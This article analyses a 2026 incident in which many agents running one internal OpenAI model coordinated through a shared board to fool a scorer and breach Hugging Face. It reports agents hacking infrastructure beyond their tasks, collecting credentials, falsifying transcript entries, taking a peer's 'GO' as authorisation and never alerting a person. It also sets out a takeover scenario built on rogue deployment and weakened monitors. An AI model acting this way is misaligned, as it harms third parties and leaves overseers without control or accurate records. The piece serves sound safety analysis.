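Some experiments were likely to break the agent's own run. Others produced information only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so that agent could not use it. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer for these experiments. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had already lost its chance of a good score, and that the information could save hundreds of others.

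To see how much an agent would have to care about the others to accept, let *p* be its chance of passing if it keeps working on its own task. Suppose its sacrifice would raise the chance of each of *n* other agents by *d*, and that it gives another agent's success a weight *w* compared with its own. It should volunteer if

*w* × *n* × *d* > *p*

If *p* is 2%, *n* is 300 and *d* is one percentage point, *w* only has to exceed about 0.007. Many volunteers had already seen a flag obtained in the wrong way and thought the scorer would fail them for it, so their *p* was close to zero. Their sacrifices are evidence of some concern for other agents, but perhaps only a little.

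One agent agreed to a risky experiment despite having a very large budget left, after reasoning that the value of its own run was "maybe already near zero". But the agent that first proposed collecting information after submission removed its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it decided the risk of failing was too high.

The agents also developed rules for working together. They could put a shared resource on hold or veto a plan, and they began signing messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. When a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate looked up how long agents had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner thanked the teammate after returning.

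At other times the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when nobody replied. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI writes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

### Why most agents joined and a few refused

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives:

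| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting or replacing their target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail. If the classifications are roughly right, the attack spread mainly because agents thought it would be useful, and only a quarter of the agents were responding to an assignment.

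The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. One went ahead because its task was impossible and "peers" were doing it. OpenAI describes another that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped took this as authorisation, which the other had no authority to give.

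Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. At least one refused after working out that another agent was probably uploading malicious files to Hugging Face, and decided to avoid what it called malicious activity. OpenAI quotes two more that declined to take part, one because it considered hacking the company clearly unethical. Since nearly all the agents ran on the same model, the ones that refused probably had much the same training as the ones that joined. They may have decided differently because of what they read first, or because of the randomness in how models choose words.

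Other agents set different limits. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first accepted the veto. The agent that objected was, judging by its name, the same one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and then the way in.

None of the agents alerted a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

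### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and most of the transcripts were extremely long, so they relied heavily on agents to read them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators did not catch them lying but could not rule it out.

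The records seem nearly complete, since the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. But agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. These falsifications were obvious, small-scale tests, and the investigators might have missed more skilful ones.

OpenAI had cut off access to the internal model, so the investigators could not rerun it under different conditions. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It covered events only up to 13 July, which left out the agents' later takeover of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI reviewed the report and removed some details, but the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

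Nobody has explained why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. All 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then or stopped soon afterwards, and activity on the board fell sharply. Because the agents stopped, we don't know whether they would have found a way to fool the scorer, or given up on Hugging Face once it proved unhelpful.

It is also unclear how much cooperation helped. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones that a similar agent probably could not have reached alone, even with much more time, but that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. A lone agent could not have used information that arrived after its run ended, but the other milestones are harder to judge.

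### Whether the agents combined spontaneously

Nobody designed this combination, and OpenAI had tried to prevent it. Engineers built the agents' shared service to install software, but the agents turned it into a message board, divided up the work and chose their own coordinators. This makes the incident a better example of spontaneous combination than Project Deal or *OpenLife*, where researchers provided the means of communication. OpenAI contributed indirectly by training the internal model to collaborate.

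But the agents had few separately developed abilities to combine. Nearly all were copies of one model, so they mostly pooled discoveries, credentials and computing time. The incident is therefore weak evidence for the patchwork hypothesis, which concerns agents with complementary skills. Being copies may also have made cooperation easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggest this was because they were similar models doing similar tasks. Agents from different companies might need longer explanations and have less reason to trust each other.

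The agents were also goal-directed before they met, since each was trying to pass a test and kept going when its first methods failed. The incident therefore shows that agents can join to form a larger agent, but not that parts without goals can combine into a system that has one. The contrast with Moltbook suggests that a common task matters a great deal, although the two groups also differed in their models, training and budgets.

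For a few days, the group behaved like a single, if disorganised, goal-directed system. It kept trying to fool the scorer when methods failed, and when some agents ran out of budget, the others continued their work. The goal came from the tests OpenAI had set and the agents' mistaken belief about how they would be scored.

Some of the agents' behavior suggests a goal beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI says certain agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for the collective. Others did work for their peers that could not improve their own scores. No person had asked for this, though training in teamwork may have encouraged it.

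If somebody had told all the agents halfway through that they had passed the tests, and they had kept collecting credentials for each other, the group would have had an aim beyond passing them.

### Cotra's interpretation and a more cautious one

Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately and were looking for answers to their tasks. In a personal commentary after the investigation, she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was struck by the number of agents, their willingness to make sacrifices for each other, the length of their projects and their attempts to falsify records.

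She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, in which they keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. The rogue agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents might gradually gain control of the company, and later of governments and armies that depended on its models.

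Her figure is an impression, and the remaining steps could be harder than the ones the agents have already taken. A rogue deployment would need an aim that outlasts any one test, and would have to stay hidden from people for a long time. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to evade people, because the agents were focused on the automated scorer. Cotra accepts this, but thinks the agents could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool human investigators. This is plausible, since the falsified entries appeared in the same transcripts she and her colleagues were reading. It is less clear why the agents would acquire a lasting aim.

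Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, gave an early and more reassuring account. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. This now looks too generous, because the investigators later found that many agents knew they were acting outside their task.

The unusual conditions are a better reason for caution. OpenAI gave impossible tasks and very large budgets to agents that had been trained to persist and had not learned to distrust each other's instructions. The agents then looked for an unintended way to get a high score, as AI systems have often done on a smaller scale. On this view, the incident is a serious failure of training and security, but it doesn't show that groups of agents tend to develop ambitions of their own.

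OpenAI provides some support for this view. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company has an obvious interest in supporting this view. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

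Even a hundredfold reduction in the rate of break-ins may not be enough when so many agents run at once. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would break into a system under test conditions, and one in 100,000 with the usual safeguards. Among 20,000 independent agents, the expected number of break-ins falls from 20 to 0.2, but the chance of at least one is still about 18%. If the agents can also exchange messages, one that finds a way in can tell all the others.
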